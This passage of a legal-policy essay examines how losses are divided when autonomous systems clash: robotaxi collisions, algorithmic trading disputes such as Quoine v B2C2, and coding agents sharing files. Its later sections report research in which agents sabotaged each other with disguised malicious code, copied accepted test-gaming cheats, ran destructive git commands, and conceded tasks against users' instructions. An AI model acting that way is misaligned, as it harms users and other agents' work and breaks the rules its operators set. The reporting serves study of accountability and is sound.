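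Logs are better evidence of what each car did next. They may show that the eastbound car detected the other car moving and had 1.5 seconds to brake, or that its software had estimated a 30% chance that the other car would go. They are less likely to show why a trained neural network made a car pull out, and they can't show whether a reasonable company would have accepted that risk.

The company also controls the recording. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before it showed the dragging. When two companies' cars collide, there are at least two recordings, and each company has a motive to expose gaps in the other's.

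Access to vehicle data varies. In California, the DMV can request video and motion data after a notice of noncompliance. Goudkamp finds it striking that Britain's 2018 Act has no rules on what data cars must record or who may see it. The 2024 Act will allow the government to make companies share data with insurers, but that power is not yet in force.

### Fault, strict liability or no-fault insurance?

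The case for dividing losses by fault is that a company that programs its cars to wait should not pay for one that programs its cars to push in. But determining fault is expensive. In the passenger's case, each percentage point is worth $500, so winning ten points would bring in $5,000, which would not pay for much expert analysis of two driving systems. The shipowners had far more at stake on each point. Large operators could reduce the cost by agreeing on a formula in advance, since they can expect their cars to collide again.

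Strict operator liability gets the passenger paid with much less argument. The operator chose to put the car on the road, can insure it, and is far easier to find than the company that wrote a particular piece of code. British claimants seldom win product liability cases, which are also expensive. Goudkamp thinks this helps explain why Parliament made insurers liable instead.

Goudkamp's main objection is that it favours some victims by luck. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car gets paid automatically, while one hit by a human driver has to prove fault. Supporters can reply that the difference will shrink as driverless cars replace ordinary ones. Goudkamp answers that this will probably take decades, and asks why Parliament should reform the law for only one type of car.

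If two driverless cars collide and both operators are strictly liable, the passenger is protected financially, but the loss still has to be divided between the operators. The court can split it equally, which ignores any difference in how the cars behaved, or go back to comparing fault.

No-fault insurance avoids the comparison. Each operator would insure its own passengers and repair its own cars, regardless of which car had priority. British motor insurers once had "knock-for-knock" agreements that did this for vehicle damage, and several American states require insurers to pay basic medical costs regardless of fault. The British government considered making injured people claim from their own insurers after all motor accidents, but decided that the change would be "too disruptive and costly at this stage". Disruption and cost are weaker objections to an agreement among a handful of robotaxi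 companies, though such an agreement would still need a separate rule for pedestrians and cyclists.

A more serious objection is that under such an agreement a fleet that drives aggressively would not pay for the damage it did to other companies' cars. Regulators could deal with some of this through permits. Since April 2026, the California DMV has been able to limit where, when and with how many cars a company operates, instead of only suspending or revoking its permit. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. Waymo said that incident caused no injuries or collisions, so a liability claim would probably have achieved nothing. But a regulator can restrict a fleet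 only if it notices a pattern, and if operators quietly repair their own cars after every disputed near tie, the regulator may not hear about most of them.

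## Who bears the loss when trading programs clash over unwritten market rules?

When two driverless cars collide, a court can split the repair bill. A clash between two trading programs usually causes no physical damage, but one firm ends up with money that another firm thinks it shouldn't have. Courts mostly handle these disputes under contract or fraud law, where one side usually keeps everything.

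Trading programs compete for prices and for places in the order of execution. Most stock exchanges fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade cryptocurrencies, has no such queue. It adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and whoever assembles the block largely decides the order within it. Pending transactions are often public, so a program can see that someone is about to buy a token, buy it first, wait for that person's purchase to raise the price, and sell immediately afterwards. Traders call this a sandwich. The other buyer loses money (Pearl, 2026, *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*), but the software allows it.

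Written rules settle who trades first on most exchanges. They are less reliable on whether a program may profit from another program's obvious malfunction. Some traders think a trade should stand at the agreed price even if that price was a mistake, and others think nobody should keep the proceeds of a plain error. The conflict is like one at a four-way stop where local custom differs from the handbook, except that a trading program may act on one of these views thousands of times before anyone notices.

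### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, continually posting offers to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that posted these offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped posting new orders for trades between ether (Ethereum's currency) and bitcoin. Quoine estimated that it had done about 98% of the market-making on its platform, and the remaining orders ran down over the next six days.

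The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes trades made on 19 April for two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform valued their positions using the few orders left, which wrongly indicated that they might not be able to repay, so it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

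That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's program normally worked out its offers from other orders on the exchange. When there were too few, it used a fallback price that its author, Maxime Boonen, had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,093 bitcoin, then worth well over $3 million. The two customers did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades, with Pulsar's "strenuous encouragement", and took the bitcoin back. By then B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of it on nine other exchanges.

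Quoine's documents conflicted on whether it could cancel the trades. Its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", but in a risk notice put on its website a month earlier, Quoine had warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". B2C2 sued. The trial judge held that the notice was not part of the contract. He also refused to imply a power to cancel, because it would have contradicted the express term. The appeal judges agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel the trades.

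### What did the programmer know?

Quoine also argued that the trades were void from the start because of unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a basic term and the other knows it. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known, but only if that party behaved unconscionably.

The doctrine of mistake is awkward to apply to programs, since no person at B2C2 or Pulsar knew that the trades were happening. Low and Mik, two legal scholars quoted in the judgment, pointed out that if nobody is aware of a contract, nobody can be aware of a mistake in it. Anyone who traded by program would then be immune from the doctrine, which they thought could not be right.

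Four of the five judges resolved this by looking at what the programmer had in mind. They asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". The judges considered knowledge up to the moment of the trade, so the test would also cover a firm that discovered a mistake after writing its program and left the program running to exploit it.

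Boonen passed this test. He had first set the fallback price at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. His program needed a price to keep running, and he wanted protection if a trade went through in strange conditions. He thought that unlikely, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The morning after the trades he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests he had not set a trap. The trial judge called his choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

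The trades were therefore binding, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The judges did, however, overturn a finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The trial judge had already declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since 2017, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

The majority might have reached much the same result without the test. It thought the customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work, but had made no mistake about the price, which their side's software had accepted exactly as designed. Under English law, a party bears the consequences of that kind of mistake even if the other side notices it. In one case the majority relied on, a company got the unloading date wrong by 11 days when it settled a claim over a ship's delay. The settlement was still binding, even though the other side had noticed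 the error and kept quiet.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises his test as whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Any human trader offered 10 bitcoin for an ether would have realised this at once. Mance also thought it could be unconscionable for a party to insist on keeping the benefit of a mistake after discovering it, even if the party had done nothing wrong before then.

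The majority considered this sort of exercise "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review the terms first, so a court should not add one afterwards.

Mance's approach seems better for a price as absurd as this one. To decide what Boonen had in mind, a court must reconstruct a programmer's thoughts, possibly years later, and the test favors a programmer who never considered who might pay 250 times the market rate over one who did. But the majority's approach makes it easier to rely on a completed trade. If the price had been 30% too high, reasonable people would disagree about whether the error was obvious, and a firm that had already resold what it bought would not know whether it still owned the proceeds.

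### Programs that learn

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which it defined as always giving the same output for the same input. The judges reasoned that such a program can only follow its programmer's instructions, so it is natural to examine what the programmer knew.

That definition is a little too broad. A trained neural network can also give the same output every time, but nobody chose those outputs one by one. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had typed in the number 10.

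Suppose B2C2 had instead trained its program on millions of past trades, and the program had picked up a pattern in which absurdly high offers sometimes find a buyer when an exchange is nearly empty. Suppose it then made the same 13 trades, though its developer had never considered a fallback price. Read strictly, the majority's test would let B2C2 keep the bitcoin, because the developer neither foresaw the offers nor meant to exploit anyone.

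One way a court could stretch the test is to hold that anyone who trains a program purely to make money should expect it to find other people's errors, since the test already covers a type of mistake rather than a particular one. In Singapore, though, that would establish only that the developer ought to have known, and the court would also have to find that B2C2 acted unconscionably. An earlier decision of the same court held that one can't act unconscionably without knowing the facts that make the conduct wrong.

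Alternatively, the court could consider what the people running the program knew. If B2C2's staff had seen it make such offers in testing and deployed it anyway, they would have had the knowledge that the developer lacked. However, this approach gives firms a reason to test less. Singapore law treats deliberately avoiding finding out as knowledge, but not an ordinary failure to check.

Mance's test is much easier to apply to a learning program because it doesn't depend on what the author foresaw. It would work equally well for a language-model agent that traded on a general instruction to make a profit. A later court could adopt it for such programs without contradicting the majority, whose reasoning covers only deterministic programs.

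### All or nothing

Neither test would have divided the loss, since the majority upheld the trades and Mance would have let them be undone. Most of the carelessness was clearly Quoine's, since it had failed to update its own program and had let its platform buy at any price. But B2C2 was arguably also a little careless in offering ether at 10 bitcoin with no check on whether the market was working. If a court had treated the trades as a collision and split the fault 80:20, B2C2 would have given back about 616 of the roughly 3,080 bitcoin it received above market value.

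Contract law has a reason for not adjusting prices according to how careful each party was. The earlier Singapore decision held that parties to a contract, unlike two drivers, owe each other no duty of care. A trader may bargain hard and need not protect the other side from a bad deal. If courts adjusted prices for carelessness, traders could not rely on a completed trade being final. Carelessness can still count against a mistaken party who asks a Singapore court to set a contract aside, but it affects only whether the court helps, not how much.

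### Did the Peraire-Bueno brothers break a rule?

In April 2023, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from automated traders on Ethereum, mostly programs that profit by buying just before other people's trades and selling just after, which is called sandwiching. Unlike the Quoine trades, this was planned, and the dispute in *United States v. Peraire-Bueno* was over whether anything forbade it.

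Ethereum validators are computers that take turns proposing blocks. Most use software called MEV-Boost, through which specialists assemble a block and the validator commits to it before seeing its contents. This protects sandwich programs, because a validator that saw the block first could rearrange their trades. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited for one to be chosen. They then used bait transactions to get the programs to buy thinly traded coins, exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost to see the block early, and replaced it with a version in which the brothers sold to the programs. The programs ended up with coins they could not easily resell.

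Prosecutors called this a bait and switch. Neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service, but prosecutors noted that MEV-Boost's specifications described it as designed to stop validators from altering blocks. Its maker, Flashbots, fixed the flaw within 24 hours, which suggests that it did not consider the brothers' move legitimate. The defence compared the move to "stealing a base in baseball", as Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* reports. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency think tank, argued in a proposed brief that a trader can be harmed without being legally wronged, and that nobody had given validators fair notice of the code of conduct prosecutors wanted to enforce.

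At a hearing in early 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty Ethereum had automatically imposed on the brothers for their invalid signature worked like a rule. Their lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive". Both readings are possible, because Ethereum's code does not specify whether its penalties are like parking fines, which imply that the driver should not have parked there, or like tolls, which only charge for using the road.

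Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Prosecutors wanted to try the brothers again.

Clarke instead acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found no evidence of one. The prosecutors had treated the validator's signature as a promise about the block. Clarke held that this ignored the signature's technical purpose, which was to identify the block's proposer so that Ethereum's incentives could work. She accepted that the scheme might have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, according to Toon (2026) in *Code is Law*. But she said the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem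 Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

The acquittal almost certainly ends the criminal case, because American prosecutors generally can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked. They could appeal in the similar case of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited a flaw in the trading service Mango Markets, because a jury had convicted him before the judge overturned the verdict.

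Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke some law that prosecutors had not charged. The owners of the trading programs could still try a civil claim, which would not necessarily require them to prove that the brothers lied. Unless such a claim succeeds, the owners bear the loss. As in the Quoine case, the gap in the written rules favoured the side whose program had come out ahead. That is a defensible way to treat professionals like the sandwichers, who knew they were in an unregulated market. It would be harsher on an ordinary customer who had assumed that the unwritten rules applied.

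### Cancelling trades by rule

Stock exchanges avoid many of these arguments by deciding in advance how far off a price must be before they can cancel a trade. American exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and their thresholds have been much more definite since September 2010. When a disruption affected more than 20 stocks, the 2010 rules allowed them to cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption began. For 5 to 20 stocks, the threshold was 10%. Exchanges later added price bands, which block most trades too far from the recent average price.

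These rules do not depend on what anyone knew or whether anyone was careless. If Quoine's contract had contained almost any such threshold, the 13 trades would have failed it, and Boonen's state of mind would not have mattered. An exchange can also apply a threshold the same day, before firms have made many further trades that rely on the doubtful ones.

The regulators adopted the 2010 thresholds because of the flash crash of 6 May that year, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In joint findings published in September, the staffs of the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of the crash to a large investor that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted 9% of the previous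 minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then rapidly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster. Other firms' programs paused as prices moved, and many market-makers withdrew. Some shares then traded at a cent or at $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody expected to use.

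The report did not divide the blame, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. The seller's program was crude, but it could not have caused the crash alone, and withdrawing from a chaotic market is a sensible precaution for each firm. The report's list of contributors was also incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

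The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash, a threshold they chose afterwards. Someone who had sold 100 shares of a $40 stock at $15.60 got the shares back, while someone who had sold at $16.40 lost $2,360. Both had done the same thing, and the firms on the other side could not have known which of their trades would stand. Announcing the new thresholds beforehand removed that uncertainty, but any threshold will still leave some traders with losses that others avoid because of a small difference in price.

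### One firm's loss

The trading firm Knight Capital bore most of the loss from its faulty trades on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders triggered. The function kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

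According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. Knight had to honour the rest, including trades in many stocks that had moved by more than 10%. Other firms, whose programs had taken the opposite side, kept their gains. Some of their staff probably realised that a competitor's system had malfunctioned, but a test based on what the programmers knew would rarely have helped Knight, because they were unlikely to have anticipated the fault on its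 eighth server when they wrote the programs.

Dividing this loss by fault would have changed little, because nearly all the fault was Knight's. The flash crash had too many contributors for dividing the loss to be practical. Collision law's method would have been most useful in a case like Quoine's, with a few identifiable parties and some carelessness on more than one side.

American options exchanges use a compromise that doesn't require assigning percentages of fault. When two professional traders make an obviously mispriced trade, the exchange usually keeps the trade but adjusts the price to near the option's estimated fair value, with a small margin against the side that made the error. Under a similar rule, B2C2 would still have sold its 309 ether, but for a little over 12 bitcoin instead of 3,093.

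## How can fault be traced among software agents that share files, tools or computing power?

Many software agents that share files now run on language models, which they use to plan a step, carry it out by editing files or running commands, read the result and repeat. Developers often run several on one project. When one agent destroys another's work, the log generally shows which command did it. Whether the command was a mistake depends on who was entitled to the file, and often nobody had decided that. By contrast, a stock exchange that cancels a bad trade has both a record of every order and a rule on which trades count.

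### Two agents and one temporary folder

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was rebuilding a program called clog-cli and had split the job among parallel sub-agents. One was working on Markdown and another on JSON, two text formats. Each deleted and recreated the same folder, /tmp/t1, for its test files. The Markdown agent set up its files first. The JSON agent then replaced them, and the Markdown agent carried on with the wrong files without noticing.

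Programmers treat /tmp as scratch space, and either agent could have cleared that folder harmlessly if working alone. If the JSON agent had started first, it would have been the one to lose its files.

*Multi-Agent Coordination in a Shared Working Tree* (Victor, 2026) reports that on 20 March 2026, one of five agents sharing a folder ran "git checkout" to inspect some earlier work. The command switched the shared files to another saved version, and the other four agents, which were in the middle of their tasks, lost work.

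Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which coding agents from three companies could start sub-agents. They found 804 coordination failures, of which 267 involved shared files or settings. In 213 of those 267, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. Some failures did little lasting harm. In one run, a sub-agent replaced the main agent's code with a differently organised version, and the main agent had to reconcile the two, but the finished program passed its test.

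Agents can also exhaust a shared resource without touching each other's files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying is reasonable for one agent, and it would be odd to blame any one of them when they all did it.

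In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model received conflicting instructions to rewrite one shared program, each in a different language, and nobody had told them about each other. All the models tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and began sabotaging them. They disabled accounts, killed competing processes and ran malicious code disguised as another agent's. Overwriting the others' code was arguably just following orders, but planting disguised malicious code is wrong whichever agent had priority, so a log of who planted it could settle part of the dispute.

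### Naming the agent and the step

Reading these logs is slow, so developers would like software to find the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. The researchers collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The labelling took them about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before the group discussed them.

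An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors qualify, the earliest one is the culprit:

$$C(\tau)=\{(i,t): Z(\tau)=1,\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\}, \qquad (i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, and $Z$ is 1 if a run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The run $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is $\tau$ with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The set $C(\tau)$ contains the decisive errors.

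Zhang and colleagues had a model, mainly GPT-4o, search each log for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the search to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the averages over their four test conditions.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
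| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method was best at identifying both the agent and the step at fault. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the agent but was worse than chance at finding the step.

Later methods do much better. *BLADE* (2026) names the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%, averaged over five sets of failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps by first filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. In BLADE's tests, a model simply given the whole log finds the right step in 52.0% of cases. Better models probably explain much of that improvement, but the tests also differ, and BLADE's include failures that researchers planted.

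Even a perfect score on such tests would not settle the dispute over /tmp/t1. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, which isn't true of agents working in parallel. It also assumes that someone can tell which actions were mistakes. If using an obvious folder name was a mistake, both agents made it, and correcting either agent's choice would have saved the test files. Under the earliest-error rule, the Markdown agent, which lost its files, is then at fault because it used the folder first. But if using the folder first gives an agent priority, the JSON agent is at fault.

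Naming one culprit also leaves out anyone who should have prevented the error. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, reexamined Zhang and colleagues' logs and found that in 58.7% of them, an agent with a supervising or checking role stayed silent during the decisive error and was not labelled as responsible. In the clog-cli case, the main agent could have given each sub-agent its own folder.

### Why a complete log is not enough

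Sometimes a log records an action but does not identify who or what took it. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes losing all unsaved changes during an agent's session on 28 March 2026. One log records the time of the Git reset to the second, but the user could not find what had triggered it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even when the log identifies the actor, it may still support several explanations of why the run failed. Assigning fault also requires a standard of conduct, so Du and Chen's auditing system records each agent's duties in advance and checks separately whether the agent caused the harm and whether it broke a duty. When they changed the duties but not the facts, 69.8% of the culpability findings flipped.

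Their system also requires agents to sign every message, but its guarantees hold only if agents influence one another solely through those messages. It can't detect influence through a shared folder, which is how the two sub-agents collided.

If nobody states a standard for fault, the attribution software applies its own. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action contributed to the failure. That rule is sensible for debugging, but two companies in a dispute might not both accept it. Language models also assign blame too readily. When Du and Chen showed them accidents with no culprit, the models named one every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

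Researchers disagree about what to do when human experts read a failure differently. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed each case until they all agreed on one agent and one step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the disagreements, on the grounds that a failure can be ambiguous. I think keeping them is better where the norm is unclear, because a unanimous label hides that competent people read the norm differently.

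### When cheating becomes the custom

A norm can also shift while agents are working. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible, so agents that made the faulty test pass were cheating.

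When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

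Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because agents with cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

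Suppose an agent joins such a team late and copies the accepted cheat, and a customer loses money because the software doesn't work. The agent broke a clear written rule, but everything in the record indicated that the team worked differently. It was in much the same position as a car at a four-way stop where everyone else inches forward.

The custom of cheating is a poor excuse for an agent that copies it, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that the developer of a model that copies cheats is partly at fault. The first agent to cheat bears more causal responsibility than the others because it set the example, but they all broke the same rule.

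I would put most of the fault on the operator, which forbade cheating in its instructions and then accepted it. Vaid found that one sentence saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of the 68 agents that read this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

The operator could also have taken simple precautions, such as running hidden tests before accepting any code. Acting early matters because a warning from an honest agent was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat was labeled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

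### Locks, queues and reservations

Engineers can avoid many of these arguments by enforcing the norm instead of relying on agents to follow it. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user complains that sub-agents sharing a folder made conflicting edits and that a destructive recovery attempt then ran unattended. Cursor's staff reply that written rules alone do not reliably stop an agent, and they recommend requiring a person's approval for destructive commands.

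The simplest protection is to keep agents apart. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 people who ran several agents at once divided the work so that the agents would not touch each other's output. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes giving each session its own copy of the project's files. Separate copies would have prevented the loss Victor describes, but not the collision over /tmp/t1, because that folder lies outside the project.

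Working on separate copies also does not make agents' changes compatible, as *Claim Plane* (2026) notes. If one agent renames a function while another writes code that calls it by its old name, the combined program will fail even if their edits don't overlap.

A lock reserves a file for one agent until it has finished. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files before editing them and announce what they are doing. Its main tests produced no conflicts in meaning between the agents' edits, compared with 5% to 10% for an earlier system that merged simultaneous edits character by character. But the claims are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. Claim Plane and *ATM* (2026) propose stricter systems, in which agents declare their planned changes and the system decides which may go ahead before any agent writes. ATM's version can also make an agent wait its turn or block it.

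A strict lock makes fault much easier to assign, since an agent that writes without permission is plainly in the wrong. But two agents can deadlock, each holding a file the other needs. If locks expire to prevent this, a slow agent may still be working when its lock runs out and another agent takes the file, so the designer has to decide beforehand which agent is in the right.

Reserving computing power serves the same purpose as locking files. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. If each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, the allowance runs out early and even agents that made few calls have to stop. A quota for each agent prevents this, though it can waste capacity when some agents are idle.

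Fault can be traced only if the system can tell the agents apart. Names that agents choose for themselves are unreliable for this. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a persistent identity linked to a named person who is accountable for the agent.

### Agents from different organisations

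A lock works only if every agent has to obey whoever runs the lock. One company can arrange that for its own agents, but it can't lock a file on another company's server or inspect that company's logs. Reid and colleagues warn that each side's records stop at its own boundary. Even a shared message format may not help, because the two companies may mean different things by a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised".

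They recommend a common identity system, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and records signed by each company. A signature commits the company to its account but does not prove that the account is true. The companies also need to agree in advance whose interpretation of the rules will apply. Otherwise each can insist that its agent acted correctly, as the two companies at the four-way stop could.

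It is unclear whether agents from different developers clash more often than agents from the same developer. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at overlapping times. The changes conflicted in 41.7% of pairs from different kinds of agent and 19.8% of pairs from the same kind. When the comparison was made within the same projects, the rates were 43.3% and 28.3%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

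Without a common authority, agents sometimes settle a conflict themselves. In Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders, 98% of the runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave way, abandoning what their users had asked for. In one of these contests, the agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. If the agents had belonged to different companies, the losers' companies could reasonably have asked who had authorised their agents to concede.

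## Can each agent's share of the blame be calculated?

When two agents are both at fault, identifying the one that made the decisive mistake does not determine how to divide the loss between them. In the Ever Smart case, Teare wavered between 70:30 and 75:25, a difference of about $590,000. Several computer scientists have proposed formulas that would replace this kind of judgement with arithmetic. Most of the formulas compare what happened with what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety looks for a breach of a coded rule.

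Each agent's share of the blame can be calculated, and the calculation can show quite precisely why one agent deserves more than another. But every formula needs inputs, such as what an agent should have expected the other to do, and the parties are likely to disagree about those inputs when a right-of-way norm is ambiguous.

### Blame for a single agent

Friedenberg and Halpern's account of blameworthiness, which discounts the added risk of harm by the cost of avoiding it, builds on a formula that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. In a slightly simplified form, the formula gives an agent that did $a$ when it could have done $a'$ a degree of blameworthiness of

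$$db(a,a')=\delta\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N},\qquad \delta=\max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi\text{ if }a)-\Pr(\varphi\text{ if }a')\big)$$

where

- $\varphi$ is the harm
- $\Pr(\varphi\text{ if }a)$ is the probability of the harm if the agent does $a$, according to some chosen set of beliefs
- $\delta$ is how much likelier the harm was under $a$ than under $a'$, or zero if $a'$ was no safer
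- $c(a)$ and $c(a')$ are the expected costs of the two actions to the agent, including time, effort and danger
- $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, which sets how heavily they count.

The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose a car pulls out after estimating a 30% chance of a crash. It could have waited, which would have removed the risk at a cost of 2% of $N$, or crept forward, which would have cut the risk to 10% at no cost. Waiting gives 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 and creeping gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the car's blameworthiness is the larger of the two, 0.294. If $N$ were ten times smaller, waiting would cost 20% of $N$ and the car's blameworthiness would fall to 0.24. The formula does not specify the right $N$, which depends on the situation.

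### A hundred fishermen

This definition gives strange results when many agents cause a harm together. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each believed his own choice would make almost no difference, so $\delta$ and his blame are both close to zero. Replacing his beliefs with more reasonable ones doesn't raise his blame, because he was right about what the others would do.

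Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They compare the actual risk of harm with the risk if the group had coordinated, then reduce the difference according to the cost of coordinating. The fishermen might, for example, have paid for sensors to monitor each other's catch or lobbied for a legal limit. If they have no common language, coordinating may be so difficult that even the group deserves little blame. If they could easily have agreed on a limit, the group's blame is close to 1. The same calculation gives the blame for every smaller group. Describing every way people might coordinate could be impossible, so Friedenberg and Halpern let the judge enter an estimated cost directly.

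They then divide the blame of the whole group with the Shapley value:

$$db_i=\sum_{G\,\ni\, i}\frac{(|G|-1)!\,(n-|G|)!}{n!}\,\big[\,gb(G)-gb(G\setminus\{i\})\,\big]$$

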